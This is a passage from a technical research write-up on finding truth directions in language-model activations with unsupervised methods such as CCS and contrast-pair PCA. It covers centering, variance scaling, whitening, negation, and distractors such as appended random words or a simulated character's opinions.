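| Cities | 51 | 97 | 58 | 46 | 59 |
| Amazon reviews | 53 | 92 | 49 | 54 | 50 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 | 51 | 52 | 49 | 53 |
| EntailmentBank | 86 | 51 | 61 | 59 | 51 |
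| SNLI | 81 | 67 | 51 | 58 | 50 |
| COPA | 49 | 46 | 53 | 48 | 65 |
| RTE | 58 | 66 | 51 | 59 | 51 |

With the same model, layer and centering, reading the activations one token later moved truth down to the second component for cities and Amazon reviews and the fourth for comparisons. On these three datasets, the top component does little better than guessing, while a lower one classifies more than 90% of the answers correctly.

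These tables show where truth ranks after centering, but not that centering caused that ranking. Schouten and Bloem used a single template for each dataset whose prompts they list, and with one template, ordinary PCA finds the same components with or without centering beforehand.

### Why the period changes the order

Schouten and Bloem expect the feature that distinguishes the two texts to be among the first components, especially at the answer token. Vicidomini's results fit this. At the word that differs between the true and the false sentence, a probe using every dimension beat a single axis by only 0.016 AUC on average, compared with 0.094 at a period after that word. Vicidomini attributes the smaller gap to the identity of the two words, which occupies a single direction, and not to a simpler representation of truth. A dominant first component at the answer token may therefore partly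 reflect the identity of the words.

Schouten and Bloem suspect that the components that outrank truth at the period are directions with high variance overall, but they don't identify them. Geography is one candidate in the cities dataset, where the two texts name different countries. Any direction that encodes a country's location would vary a lot between difference vectors, whichever text is true. Geography can't explain the Amazon reviews, where the answers are "negative" and "positive" in every pair.

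### Ranking by contrast instead of variance

If high overall variance is the problem, one remedy is to discount it. For a direction w, let A and B again be the projections of the centered activations on x+ and x-. CRC-TPC picks the direction with the largest Var(A - B). Schouten and Bloem propose two other scores:

- difference-relative contrast (DRC): Var(A - B) - [Var(A) + Var(B)] = -2Cov(A, B)
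- ratio-relative contrast (RRC): Var(A - B) / [Var(A) + Var(B)]

DRC keeps only the covariance term, so a direction scores well when the two texts move in opposite ways along it. RRC is the ratio introduced earlier, which reaches its maximum of 2 when the texts are exact opposites. Three made-up directions show how the rankings differ:

| Direction | Var(A) = Var(B) | Cov(A, B) | Var(A - B) | DRC | RRC |
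|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but perfectly opposed | 1 | -1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Strong and unrelated | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong and slightly opposed | 10 | -2 | 24 | 4 | 1.2 |

PCA ranks the perfectly opposed direction last. DRC ranks it above the unrelated direction but below the slightly opposed one, because covariance still grows with the size of the activations. RRC ranks it first, but can also give a high score to a direction with hardly any variance, where the opposition may be noise.

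Both scores have exact solutions. Let D be the matrix whose rows are the difference vectors, and let X be the matrix containing the centered activations of both texts. DRC solves

(DᵀD - XᵀX)w = μw

and RRC solves

DᵀDw = λXᵀXw

In each case, the solution is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Solving the second equation amounts to whitening the activations first, which is a form of variance scaling. Unlike CCS, neither method needs a random starting point. On SNLI at the answer token, CCS's accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over the 30 runs.

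One could also start from the sum of the two activations, which should vary little along a truth direction. Schouten and Bloem show that this gives the same directions in reverse order, because Var(A + B) - [Var(A) + Var(B)] is 2Cov(A, B). They had hoped the two approaches would separate the best direction for classifying texts from the best direction for changing the model's behavior, but both have the same solution.

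At the period, the new scores raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points on EntailmentBank and SNLI, where truth already came first. They helped far more on the three datasets where truth had fallen behind:

| Dataset | Top component | Best of the first five | DRC | RRC | CCS (median run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 51% | 97% (2nd) | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 92% (2nd) | 93% | 93% | 93% |
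| Comparisons | 56% | 94% (4th) | 93% | 94% | 92% |

The gains are as large as 48 points over the top component but at most 2 points over the best component. In all three cases, PCA had already found a good truth direction but ranked it too low.

The last column also complicates the idea that contrast pairs account for nearly all of the methods' accuracy. Averaged over the nine datasets, CRC-TPC scores 82% at the answer token and the median CCS run 84%, a gap much like the one in the 2022 results. At the period, CRC-TPC falls to 69% while CCS stays at 84%. The texts that Burns and colleagues used ended in the answer, so their setup was closer to the first case, which may largely explain why the two methods nearly tied. Although its confidence term favors high-variance directions, CCS did not settle on the top component when truth was in a lower one.

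### When another contrast comes first

Neither DRC nor RRC helped on COPA, where both scored between 47% and 53%. A typical prompt gives an event, "The bar closed", and asks whether the more likely cause is that it was crowded or that it was 3 AM. Schouten and Bloem looked at the pairs with the largest projections on DRC's top direction to find out what that direction represented at the answer token.

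The direction followed sentiment. When a host served dinner, "His guests went hungry" projected to 3.2 and "His guests were gracious" to -2.3. When a man cut in line, "I confronted him" projected to 2.3 and "I smiled at him" to -2.9. The unpleasant option had the positive projection in both cases, although it was the wrong answer in the first and the right answer in the second. Pairs without a clear difference in sentiment, such as a burglary setting off the alarm or happening while the owners slept, had projections near zero.

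DRC's second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, compared with 68% for the best CCS run and 71% for the second component of plain PCA. Discounting overall variance didn't move truth ahead of sentiment, because the two options in a COPA pair often have opposite sentiments. Sentiment therefore fits DRC's criterion as well as truth does, and the contrast it produces is stronger.

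Something similar seems to happen in LIAR, a set of political claims with separate labels for factual correctness and political stance. Even when Canavan and colleagues asked about correctness, the top component of the centered differences agreed more with the stance labels. Of the methods they tested, only ensembles that summed the scores from the first 128 or 256 components agreed more with the correctness labels. This suggests that much of the truth signal lay below the first component, though it doesn't show how far below.

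Schouten and Bloem suggest checking the eigenvalues to detect this problem. For Amazon reviews at the answer token, the first DRC eigenvalue is clearly larger than the rest. For COPA, the first two stand out, and for SNLI, the decline is gradual. CCS was also less reliable on the datasets with flatter eigenvalues. The check would be useful in practice because it needs no labels, but it only shows whether one contrast dominates. If every pair in a dataset differed strongly in sentiment, one eigenvalue would stand out, but its direction would track sentiment instead of truth.

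### Negation and the choice of layer

For negated statements, a short calculation predicts the order of the components. Vicidomini compared the average difference between true and false statements for affirmative sentences, t_A, with the same average for negated ones, t_N. At layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the cosine between them was -0.415, so they pointed partly in opposite directions. Suppose that the two vectors are equally long, that half of the pairs are of each kind, and that nothing else varies. The principal components are then t_A - t_N and t_A + t_N, with variances in the ratio

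(1 + 0.415) : (1 - 0.415)

This gives the first component a share of 71% and the second 29%. The second component separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. The first is an interaction feature, which tracks whether the sentence would be true with any "not" removed.

The measured result agreed. When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated pairs, the leading direction at layer 15 had a cosine of 0.959 with t_A - t_N and only 0.157 with t_A + t_N. Vicidomini didn't center the differences, but centering would hardly have changed the outcome, because differences within randomly ordered pairs would average close to zero.

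Schouten and Bloem found the opposite order in Llama-2-7b. They wrote four versions of each cities statement, affirmative or negated and with the right or wrong country, and applied DRC to all six pairings. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second tracked whether the country was right, and the third tracked whether the statement was negated. Each feature differs in four of the six pairings, so the design doesn't favor any of them.

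The choice of layer could account for the disagreement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured the two kinds of truth direction at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. The models also differ, so layer may not fully explain the disagreement, but a statement about the rank of truth needs to specify a layer.

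### How much of the variance is truth?

Accuracy by component shows where truth ranks, but not how much variance it explains. A second-ranked truth component could have nearly as much variance as the first or a hundredth of it. Schouten and Bloem plot DRC eigenvalues, but these aren't variances and can be negative, so they can't be converted to shares of variance. No published study seems to report truth's share of the variance in difference vectors before and after centering.

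The closest available figures come from Poulis and colleagues. They trained a probe on labeled single statements, using mean-centered activations from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and measured the share of total variance along the probe's direction. They also identified the orthogonal direction with the most variance.

| Task | Truth direction | Largest direction at right angles |
|---|---|---|
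| City is in a country | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| City is not in a country | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two such facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Counting over 2 cities | 3.3% | 11.6% |
| Counting over 5 cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| Counting over 6 cities, two countries | 1.1% | 34.8% |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Arithmetic, two operations | 0.7% | 36.0% |
| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% |

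The truth direction has more variance than its largest rival on two of the nine tasks. In one-step arithmetic, it has about a thirtieth of its rival's variance, yet the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones well. A method with labels can therefore find truth even when truth's share of the variance is small, but a method that looks only at the top component would have serious difficulty. These measurements may understate truth's variance, because a trained probe tends to tilt away from noisy directions and so picks a direction with less variance than the truth component itself.

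Truth's rank also depends on how varied the statements are. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), the top two components of Llama-3.1-8B activations separate true from false statements about cities almost perfectly by layer 14. For more varied claims, the two groups overlap at every layer. The paper's explanation is that wording and syntax dominate the variance of longer sentences.

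All of these figures are for single statements, and truth should do better in difference vectors because much of the competing variance cancels. Suppose truth has a share τ of the variance in single statements and reverses exactly between x+ and x-, so that its variance in the differences is 4τ. If everything else has a correlation of ρ between the two texts, it contributes 2(1 - ρ)(1 - τ). Once centering has removed the answer-word offset, truth's share of the difference vectors is

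2τ / [2τ + (1 - ρ)(1 - τ)]

For τ = 17%, as in the cities task, this gives 45% when ρ is 0.5 and 80% when ρ is 0.9. For τ = 1%, as in one-step arithmetic, it gives 4% and 17% for the same values of ρ. Truth could therefore dominate the differences or remain a minor part of them, depending on how closely the paired activations match.

Anyone who already runs CRC-TPC could measure truth's rank directly with little extra work. PCA computes the variance and direction of every component, so a researcher with labeled test questions could report each component's variance and accuracy. Comparing the ranks before and after centering would require either several templates or uncentered PCA as the starting point.

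## Does rescaling the variance make truth easier to find?

Papers on contrast pairs use "variance normalization" for several different operations. Dividing all activations by the same number leaves the principal components in the same order, but dividing each coordinate by its own number can move truth from the second component to the first, or the reverse.

### Three operations with one name

All three operations start from centered activations with d coordinates.

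| Operation | What it does to the x+ activations | Numbers to estimate when d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| One scalar per side | Divides the whole vector by σ+ | 1 |
| One scalar per coordinate | Divides coordinate j by its own standard deviation | 4,096 |
| Whitening | Multiplies the vector by Σ^(-1/2), where Σ is a covariance matrix | about 8.4 million |

Burns and colleagues describe the first in an appendix. They divide the x+ activations by their average length "times √d", and do the same for x-. Taken literally, this gives vectors with a typical length of 1/√d. They more likely meant dividing by the average length and then multiplying by √d, so that a typical coordinate is about 1. The two readings differ by a factor of d, which is 1,024 for UnifiedQA and 4,096 for GPT-J.

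Laurito and colleagues write the normalization as (φ(x+) - μ+)/σ+, where σ+ is the standard deviation of the x+ activations. σ+ could be a single number or one number per coordinate, though their aim of "unit variance" fits the second reading better.

*Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* reports that the released code scales the length of the vectors instead of each coordinate, and lists this as a mismatch with the paper. The scaling matches the paper's appendix, so the complaint probably refers to an earlier version of the paper. The GitHub version also doesn't normalize variance by default, according to the same list. *Discovering Latent Knowledge Without Supervision*, a code walkthrough that borrows much of its code from the GitHub version, has a normalization function that only subtracts the mean. Two people who ran "the original code" may therefore have normalized differently.

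*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) presents a later software package. It describes a new optimizer and Platt scaling but not how the package normalizes activations, so it doesn't show whether rescaling the variance helps. Platt scaling is a different operation that adjusts a probe's output score with a learned multiplier and offset.

### One number for each side

If σ+ and σ- are equal, scaling divides every difference vector by the same number. This scales the variance in every direction by the same factor, so the truth direction keeps its rank by variance and its share of the total variance.

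If they aren't equal, content that the two texts share no longer cancels. Let c_i be the centered pair average and h_i half the centered difference vector, so that the centered activations are c_i + h_i and c_i - h_i. Scaling each side and then subtracting gives

(c_i + h_i)/σ+ - (c_i - h_i)/σ- = (1/σ+ - 1/σ-) c_i + (1/σ+ + 1/σ-) h_i

The first term adds shared content to the difference vectors. With σ+ = 1 and σ- = 1.1, the coefficients are 0.091 and 1.909, so a direction of shared content ranks above truth if its standard deviation is more than 21 times that of truth in h_i. The threshold is 201 times if the two scalars differ by 1%, and 5 times if they differ by 50%.

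This kind of leak is probably small in most datasets. In the one-step arithmetic task that Poulis and colleagues measured, the highest-variance direction at right angles to truth had about 33 times truth's variance, or 5.7 times its standard deviation. Even if that direction were identical in both texts and truth reversed exactly, the two scalars would have to differ by about 42% before the leaked content had more variance than truth. If they differed by 10%, the leak would have 7% of truth's variance.

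Unequal scalars can also remove an existing leak. If the model represents the same content 1.1 times as strongly in the "No" texts, the centered activations are c_i + h_i and 1.1c_i - h_i. Their unscaled difference contains -0.1c_i, and dividing the second activation by 1.1 removes it. So separate scalars help when the shared content differs in size between the two sides, but they cause a leak when σ+ and σ- differ for another reason.

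Burns and colleagues' formula could produce such a spurious gap because, as written, it uses the lengths of the activations before centering, which depend on the mean as well as the spread. Suppose the two sides have equal spread, but the "Yes" activations have an average length of 10 and the "No" activations 11 because their means differ. Dividing by these lengths makes the "Yes" spread 10% larger than the "No" spread. Measuring the spread after centering avoids this. For CRC-TPC, skipping the scalars or using the same one on both sides is simpler still.

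### Why reports about CCS disagree

Most of the direct evidence consists of remarks. Burns and colleagues call scaling less essential than centering and say that CCS works without it. Angsten and Hays leave it out, saying it doesn't affect the performance of CCS. According to the bug list, however, variance normalization "matters a lot" with even slight regularization (any pressure that keeps the probe's weights small). None of the three sources gives accuracies with and without scaling.

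These statements can all be true. If every activation becomes k times larger, a probe with weights θ/k gives exactly the same probabilities as before:

(θ/k) · (kφ) + b = θ · φ + b

If the activations are multiplied by k, dividing the probe's weights θ by k keeps its outputs the same, so without regularization, scaling doesn't change how low the CCS loss can go. With a penalty proportional to the squared length of θ, the rescaled probe's penalty is 1/k² of the original. Making activations 10 times larger therefore has the same effect as making the penalty on the weights 100 times weaker.

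CCS normally uses some regularization. Roger trained it with AdamW, an optimizer that by default shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Turning off this shrinkage made the loss on test questions much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat. Roger didn't vary the scale of the activations, but the result shows that CCS is sensitive to weight shrinkage, and scale can strengthen or weaken the effect of that shrinkage.

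Scale can also affect training without regularization. At each step, AdamW changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate, regardless of the activations' scale. Burns and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for 1,000 passes through the data. With 1,024 coordinates, one step can change a text's score before the sigmoid by up to about 10 if the vectors have length √d, but by only about 0.01 if they have length 1/√d, which is the literal reading of the appendix. Training might therefore overshoot in the first case and be slow in the second. *CCS-Lib* replaces AdamW with LBFGS, which adapts its steps to the shape of the loss and should depend less on the overall scale.

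Laurito and colleagues don't isolate the effect of scaling either, because they compare normalization over a whole dataset with normalization within clusters, and both methods divide by σ. A controlled test would keep the activations, the centering and the optimizer fixed and change only the division by σ.

### One number for each coordinate

Burns and colleagues argue that raw variance is an unreliable measure of a feature's importance to the model. A network could represent a feature at ten times the size in one layer and read it at a tenth of the strength in the next. The network's behavior would stay the same, but the feature's variance would be 100 times larger, so PCA would rank it higher. The argument is less exact for transformers, which typically normalize the whole activation vector between layers, so enlarging one feature shrinks the others.

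Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes differences in size between coordinates. If a coordinate has the same standard deviation on both sides and a correlation of ρ between the two texts, the variance of its difference after scaling is

Var(A - B) = 1 + 1 - 2ρ = 2(1 - ρ)

After rescaling, only a coordinate's correlation between the two texts matters, not its original size. The covariance matrices used in PCA become correlation matrices.

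The table works through two made-up examples. Each has two uncorrelated coordinates, which are therefore the principal components.

| Example | Coordinate | Variance in each text | Correlation between texts | Variance of difference, unscaled | Variance of difference, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large distractor | 100 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.2 |
| A | Truth | 1 | -1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | Truth plus shared content | 5 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.8 |
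| B | Noise | 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 2 |

In example A, the distractor mostly cancels between the two texts, but its variance is so large that the remaining tenth still hides truth. Scaling moves truth from second place to first and raises its share of the variance from 17% to 95%. In example B, truth starts with 99.5% of the variance. Its coordinate also holds a lot of shared content, which cancels in the difference but inflates the standard deviation that scaling divides by. Scaling also makes the noise coordinate ten times larger, and truth drops to second place with 29% of the variance.

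The benefit of scaling in Example A also depends on which coordinates the model happens to use. Rotating the example by 45 degrees leaves its geometry unchanged but removes the benefit. The distractor then lies along (1, 1)/√2 and truth along (1, -1)/√2, so each coordinate has a variance of 50.5, which is half of the distractor's 100 plus half of truth's 1. Scaling divides both coordinates by the same number, so truth stays in second place with about 1% of the variance.

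Per-coordinate scaling is most useful when unwanted variance is concentrated in a few coordinates. Such concentration is plausible because many transformers have outlier dimensions, a handful of coordinates with much larger values than the rest. But an outlier can interfere with finding the truth direction only if it differs between the two texts by an amount that varies from pair to pair, because centering and subtraction remove any other contribution. Studies of outlier dimensions usually look at single texts, so they don't show how often this happens in contrast pairs.

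Outlier dimensions also affect the simpler method of scaling by length. A vector with one coordinate at 500 and 4,095 coordinates at 1 has a length of about 504, nearly all of it from the outlier. If the outlier averages 500 in the "Yes" texts and 550 in the "No" texts, the scaling factors for the two sets differ by almost 10%, so the content they share in the other coordinates no longer fully cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

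Using separate standard deviations for x+ and x- can cause the same leak one coordinate at a time. With 600 training pairs, as Burns and colleagues had for most single prompts, the random error in a standard deviation is about 3% for normally distributed data. That error would rarely matter, but it grows with fewer pairs.

### Whitening

Whitening gives every direction the same variance, including directions that mix several coordinates. Let Σ be the average of the covariance matrices of the x+ and x- activations, and multiply both sides by Σ^(-1/2). PCA on the resulting difference vectors ranks each original direction by

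Var(A - B) / {[Var(A) + Var(B)]/2} = 4Var(h) / [Var(c) + Var(h)]

where h and c are the projections of the half-difference and the pair average. This is twice Schouten and Bloem's ratio-relative contrast and ranges from 0 to 4. Stretching the activations along a direction multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, so truth's rank no longer depends on how large its representation is. Rotating the coordinates doesn't matter either. In both versions of example A, whitening gives truth a score of 4 and the distractor 0.2.

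The effect of whitening depends on which vectors are used to compute Σ. If a researcher computed Σ from the difference vectors, whitening would give all their principal components equal variance, so there would be no top component.

Whitening also makes the search less sensitive to label balance. In plain PCA, truth's variance shrinks in proportion to 4p(1 - p), where p is the fraction of pairs in which x+ is true. In the ratio, that factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator. For example, let truth have a variance of 1 in h when the data are balanced, and let shared content add 0.1 along the same direction:

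| p | Truth's variance in plain PCA | Truth's variance after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 3.64 |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 3.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 1.13 |

At p = 0.9, truth loses 64% of its variance in plain PCA but only 14% after whitening. Whitening helps only with finding the direction, and the threshold at zero would still be in the wrong place.

Like per-coordinate scaling, whitening can amplify noise. Example B has uncorrelated coordinates, so whitening ranks truth second there too. The problem is much worse when there are fewer pairs than coordinates. After centering, 600 pair averages span at most 599 of the 4,096 dimensions in GPT-J's activations, so every pair average projects to exactly zero along many directions. Along any such direction, the two texts in every training pair have exactly opposite values, and the score is 4 if the difference vectors vary. Up to 599 independent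 directions can tie for first place, whether or not they are related to truth.

Schouten and Bloem's ratio method performed about as well as their method based on covariance alone, so this problem evidently didn't arise in their experiments. Pooling nine prompts would give about 5,400 pairs, which would remove the guaranteed tie. But paraphrases of the same question have similar activations, so they add less information than 4,800 new questions would.

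A standard remedy is to add a constant λ to the denominator, which penalizes directions with very little variance. The next table shows the result for example A, with an added direction that has a variance of only 0.01 in each text but happens to be perfectly opposed.

| λ | Truth | Large distractor | Chance direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.0004 |

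With λ = 0, truth ties with noise. With λ = 100, the ranking is the same as in plain PCA, and the distractor comes first. Truth ranks clearly first only at intermediate values of λ. Scale may seldom matter this much in practice, since bimodal search, which also ignores it, beat CRC-TPC by a wide margin only on T0. Scale may not explain all of that result, because bimodal search also looks for clusters.

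A researcher can choose λ without labels by finding the top direction on half of the pairs and computing its contrast ratio on the other half. If the two texts in each pair took opposite values along that direction only by chance, the ratio should be much lower on the second half. This check wouldn't catch a distractor that reliably takes opposite values in the two texts, as sentiment often does in COPA, because its ratio would stay high on new pairs.

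## Why do some distractors survive mean subtraction?

When Farquhar and colleagues appended "Banana" to both texts in half of their contrast pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the other half, unsupervised methods often sorted the pairs by that word instead of by truth. In the additive model, the word is part of the shared content c_i, so subtracting one activation from the other should remove it, even without centering. The word probably survives because it changes how the model represents the preceding answer, and this change doesn't cancel.

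### Consistency doesn't single out truth

The CCS loss gives no protection against such a result, as Farquhar and colleagues proved. Take any yes-or-no property of a question q, and let h(q) be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. The property could be "ends in Banana" or "mentions a country". Now define a probe by

p(x+) = h(q) and p(x-) = 1 - h(q)

The proof is to substitute these values into the loss. The two probabilities sum to 1, so the consistency term is 0. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is also 0. The loss is therefore at its minimum, and the probe's answer to every question is h(q).

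A second theorem uses the symmetric version of the loss to cover probes that are less than certain. If a probe gives a pair the probabilities (0.9, 0.2), its loss on that pair is 0.01 + 0.01. Replacing each probability p with 1 - p gives (0.1, 0.8), which has the same loss but the opposite answer. Making this swap on exactly the questions where the probe disagrees with h turns any probe into a classifier for h without changing its loss.

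These probes exist as functions of the text, but a linear probe may not be able to express them. To detect "Banana" in this way, a probe has to score "positive" above "negative" when the text ends in "Banana" and below it when the text ends in "Shed". No linear probe can do that if the activation is just the sum of one vector for the answer and one for the appended word. The theorems therefore show that the loss alone can't justify CCS, but they don't show which features a real probe will find.

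### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla-70B, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They used IMDb, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (classifying a text by topic). Each dataset had one template and balanced answers. They normalized x+ and x- separately, subtracting the mean and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, so the distractors had to survive scaling as well as centering. They ran every method from 50 random starting points and reported all the runs.

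When either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to each IMDb review, every unsupervised method tested on Chinchilla fell to about 50% accuracy at classifying the review's sentiment. PCA and k-means clustering instead identified the added word with high accuracy. CCS's results depended on its initialization, and many runs distinguished the two words with 100% accuracy.

The appended word didn't always determine what the probes found. On DBpedia, Chinchilla's top component followed the correct answer and its second followed the appended word, so PCA still did well, while CCS sometimes found one and sometimes the other. T5-11B behaved like Chinchilla on IMDb and BoolQ, with lower accuracies. On DBpedia, its unsupervised probes stayed near chance, although logistic regression with labels solved the task. The random words affected T5-FLAN-XXL less, but some of its CCS runs still found them.

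The second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and after each review it stated that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. Probes on Chinchilla predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the actual sentiment poorly, and the choice of layer made little difference. Stating the opinion once was enough to distract the probes on Chinchilla and T5-11B, while the prompts for T5-FLAN-XXL in the main comparison repeated it five times.

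In the third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text. The prompt contained worked examples in which Alice chose the right topic except when it was "company", and an explanation that she avoided that answer because she disliked capitalism. Half of the texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answer on these texts, while doing relatively well on the other topics. PCA and k-means stayed accurate. The effect also did not appear in T5-FLAN-XXL, so the evidence for this subtler distractor is much weaker than for the first two.

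In a further test with no added distractor, Chinchilla's probes did worse on TruthfulQA with a plain prompt than with one that asked for literal interpretation and careful research. Every text under a given prompt contains the same instruction, so centering should remove any constant effect the instruction has, but centering can't undo a change in how clearly the model separates true answers from false ones.

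### How a shared word gets into the difference

Laurito and colleagues attribute the first two results to an interaction term, here a direction for the combination of the answer and the distractor.

Let g be the vector for the appended word, added for "Banana" and subtracted for "Shed". Let a be the answer-word offset as before, and let e be the interaction vector, added when the text combines "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed", and subtracted otherwise. Leaving out truth and the rest of the content, the four cases are:

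| Appended word | Answer | Activation | After centering x+ and x- separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | g + a + e | g + e |
| Banana | negative | g - a - e | g - e |
| Shed | positive | -g + a - e | -g - e |
| Shed | negative | -g - a + e | -g + e |

The mean of the "positive" texts is a, because g and e each appear once with a plus and once with a minus. The mean of the "negative" texts is -a for the same reason. Centering therefore removes the answer word and nothing else. Subtracting "negative" from "positive" then removes g, but leaves 2e for a "Banana" pair and -2e for a "Shed" pair. With u_i = +1 for "Banana" and -1 for "Shed", and with truth put back in, the centered difference vector is

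2u_i e + 2s_i t

The two terms have the same form. A probe along e, which the first theorem describes, gives the two texts of a pair opposite scores, just as a probe along t does. A probe along g would give both texts the same score, which the consistency term penalizes.

To illustrate what happens to the ranking, suppose that a, g, e and t are at right angles and have lengths 10, 5, 2 and 1, and that words and correct answers are balanced and independent. The table gives the average squared projection on each direction. This equals the variance, except for the answer word in the middle column.

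| Part | Single texts | Difference vectors, not centered | Difference vectors, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer word | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| Appended word | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Truth | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Truth's share rises from 0.8% in single texts to 20% in centered differences, but the interaction's share rises by the same factor, from 3% to 80%. Taking differences and centering them removes the components that were larger than both, so the longer of the two remaining vectors ranks first. In this model, truth outranks the word in DBpedia because t is longer than e there, but not in IMDb, where t is shorter.

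Whitening wouldn't distinguish t from e either, because the two texts in every pair take exactly opposite values along both directions.

An even split between the words is the worst case. If a fraction f of the pairs ends in "Banana", centering multiplies the interaction's variance by 4f(1 - f). Label imbalance reduces truth's variance in the same way. In the example, the interaction's variance falls from 16 to 5.8 at f = 0.9, where truth still doesn't come first, and to 3.0 at f = 0.95, where it does. If every pair ends in "Banana", centering removes the interaction.

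The mechanism doesn't require a perfect XOR, meaning a feature that is on when exactly one of two others is. Let Δ_B be the change in activation from "negative" to "positive" in texts ending in "Banana", and Δ_S the same change in texts ending in "Shed". With an even split, the average change is (Δ_B + Δ_S)/2, and what remains after centering is

±(Δ_B - Δ_S)/2

Some variation from a distractor survives mean subtraction whenever the appended word affects how the model represents the answer. For example, a direction might have the value 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and 0 otherwise. The difference within a pair is then 1 for "Banana" pairs and 0 for "Shed" pairs, so subtracting the mean leaves ±0.5, with a variance of 0.25. An XOR direction of the same size leaves ±1, with a variance of 1. Weaker interactions therefore also survive, but with less variance.

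Truth in these datasets is also an interaction between the answer and the question. Both texts in a pair contain the same film review, and a text is true when its answer matches whether the review is favorable. If we replace "ends in Banana" with "is favorable" in the table of four cases, e becomes t. This is the basic difficulty for mean subtraction, because an operation that removed every such interaction would remove truth too.

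### Do models really represent such combinations?

The explanation depends on the claim that language models represent the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features, meaning whether exactly one of the two is present. Many researchers would have doubted this, and Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, set out to refute it but ended up supporting it. Marks took statements such as "The city of Chicago is in the United States" and their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes on layer 14 of Llama-2-13B detected whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements, even though the model has no obvious use for that combination.

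In a second test, Marks centered the negated and affirmative statements separately, a procedure close to contrast-pair normalization. This stops a linear probe from detecting "not", but probes could still detect the combination of "Alice" and "not". Marks obtained similar results with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then by "banana" or "shed", a format that resembles the prompts in the original experiment.

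These probes were trained with labels, so their accuracy shows that the information is present but not that it accounts for much variance. In Marks's plots of the principal components, "not" lay along the first component and "Alice" along the third, while their combination became visible only from about the sixth. That fits the made-up example, where the interaction is a small part of a single text's activation and becomes the largest part only after the bigger features cancel.

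It is less clear why a model would have such directions. To check whether they arise by chance in any large network, Marks shuffled Llama's weights. Probes on the shuffled network could still detect "Alice" and "not" separately, but not the combination. Detecting the combination requires more than 75% accuracy, because a probe that detects "at least one of the two" is right in three of the four cases. Training must therefore play some part. Marks favored the explanation, without much confidence, that the model computes many other features that correlate slightly with the combination, and that a probe can add up their signals.

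Replies to the post offered other explanations. One was that the features interfere with each other. If the same attention heads carry information about both, they may write "Alice" into the activation slightly differently when "not" is also present, and a probe can detect this difference if it is consistent. Another was that combinations of features are useful to later layers. If two features and their XOR have separate directions, later layers can compute any logical function of the two features with a linear operation, so a model might compute many combinations before it is clear which ones will be needed.

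The origin of these directions hardly matters for mean subtraction, since Δ_B differs from Δ_S under each account. But interference might leave only a small interaction, whereas a combination that helps the model predict text could be large. The random-word prompts may have been especially favorable to interference, because the activations came from the last token, which was the distractor itself. The model had to carry the answer forward to a token that differed between the two groups.

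Interaction features seem to be common in larger models, but a researcher can't assume that every distractor has one. One reply to Marks tested a different model, combining Alice or Bob with the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes reached over 90% on each feature separately but at most 75% on the combination, which does not exceed the threshold. In Pythia-70M, a very small model, probes beat 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

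### A simpler reading of Alice's opinion

For the explicit opinion, there is a natural candidate for the interaction. The prompt says what Alice thinks and ends with an answer, so the answer either repeats Alice's word or contradicts it. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, their results don't show whether the probe tracks Alice's belief or only whether the two words are the same:

| Alice's word | Answer | Same word? |
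|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | yes |
| positive | negative | no |
| negative | positive | no |
| negative | negative | yes |

A direction for "same word" has the same pattern as e in the earlier table. Its sign in the difference vector depends only on Alice's word, so a probe that detects repetition would predict Alice's opinion perfectly. Repetition is very useful for predicting text, so the model plausibly has a strong direction for it. The unsupervised methods still fail in this experiment, but the result is weaker evidence that they find the beliefs of simulated characters.

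The implicit opinion is harder to explain by repetition because the prompt doesn't contain Alice's answer to the new text. The probes might represent what Alice believes, or just which answer is more likely to come next after several examples of her behavior. Either feature would take opposite values in the two texts of a contrast pair. Because the order of the options was random, the feature would average about zero over the dataset, so subtracting the mean would not remove it.

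### Later tests with added features

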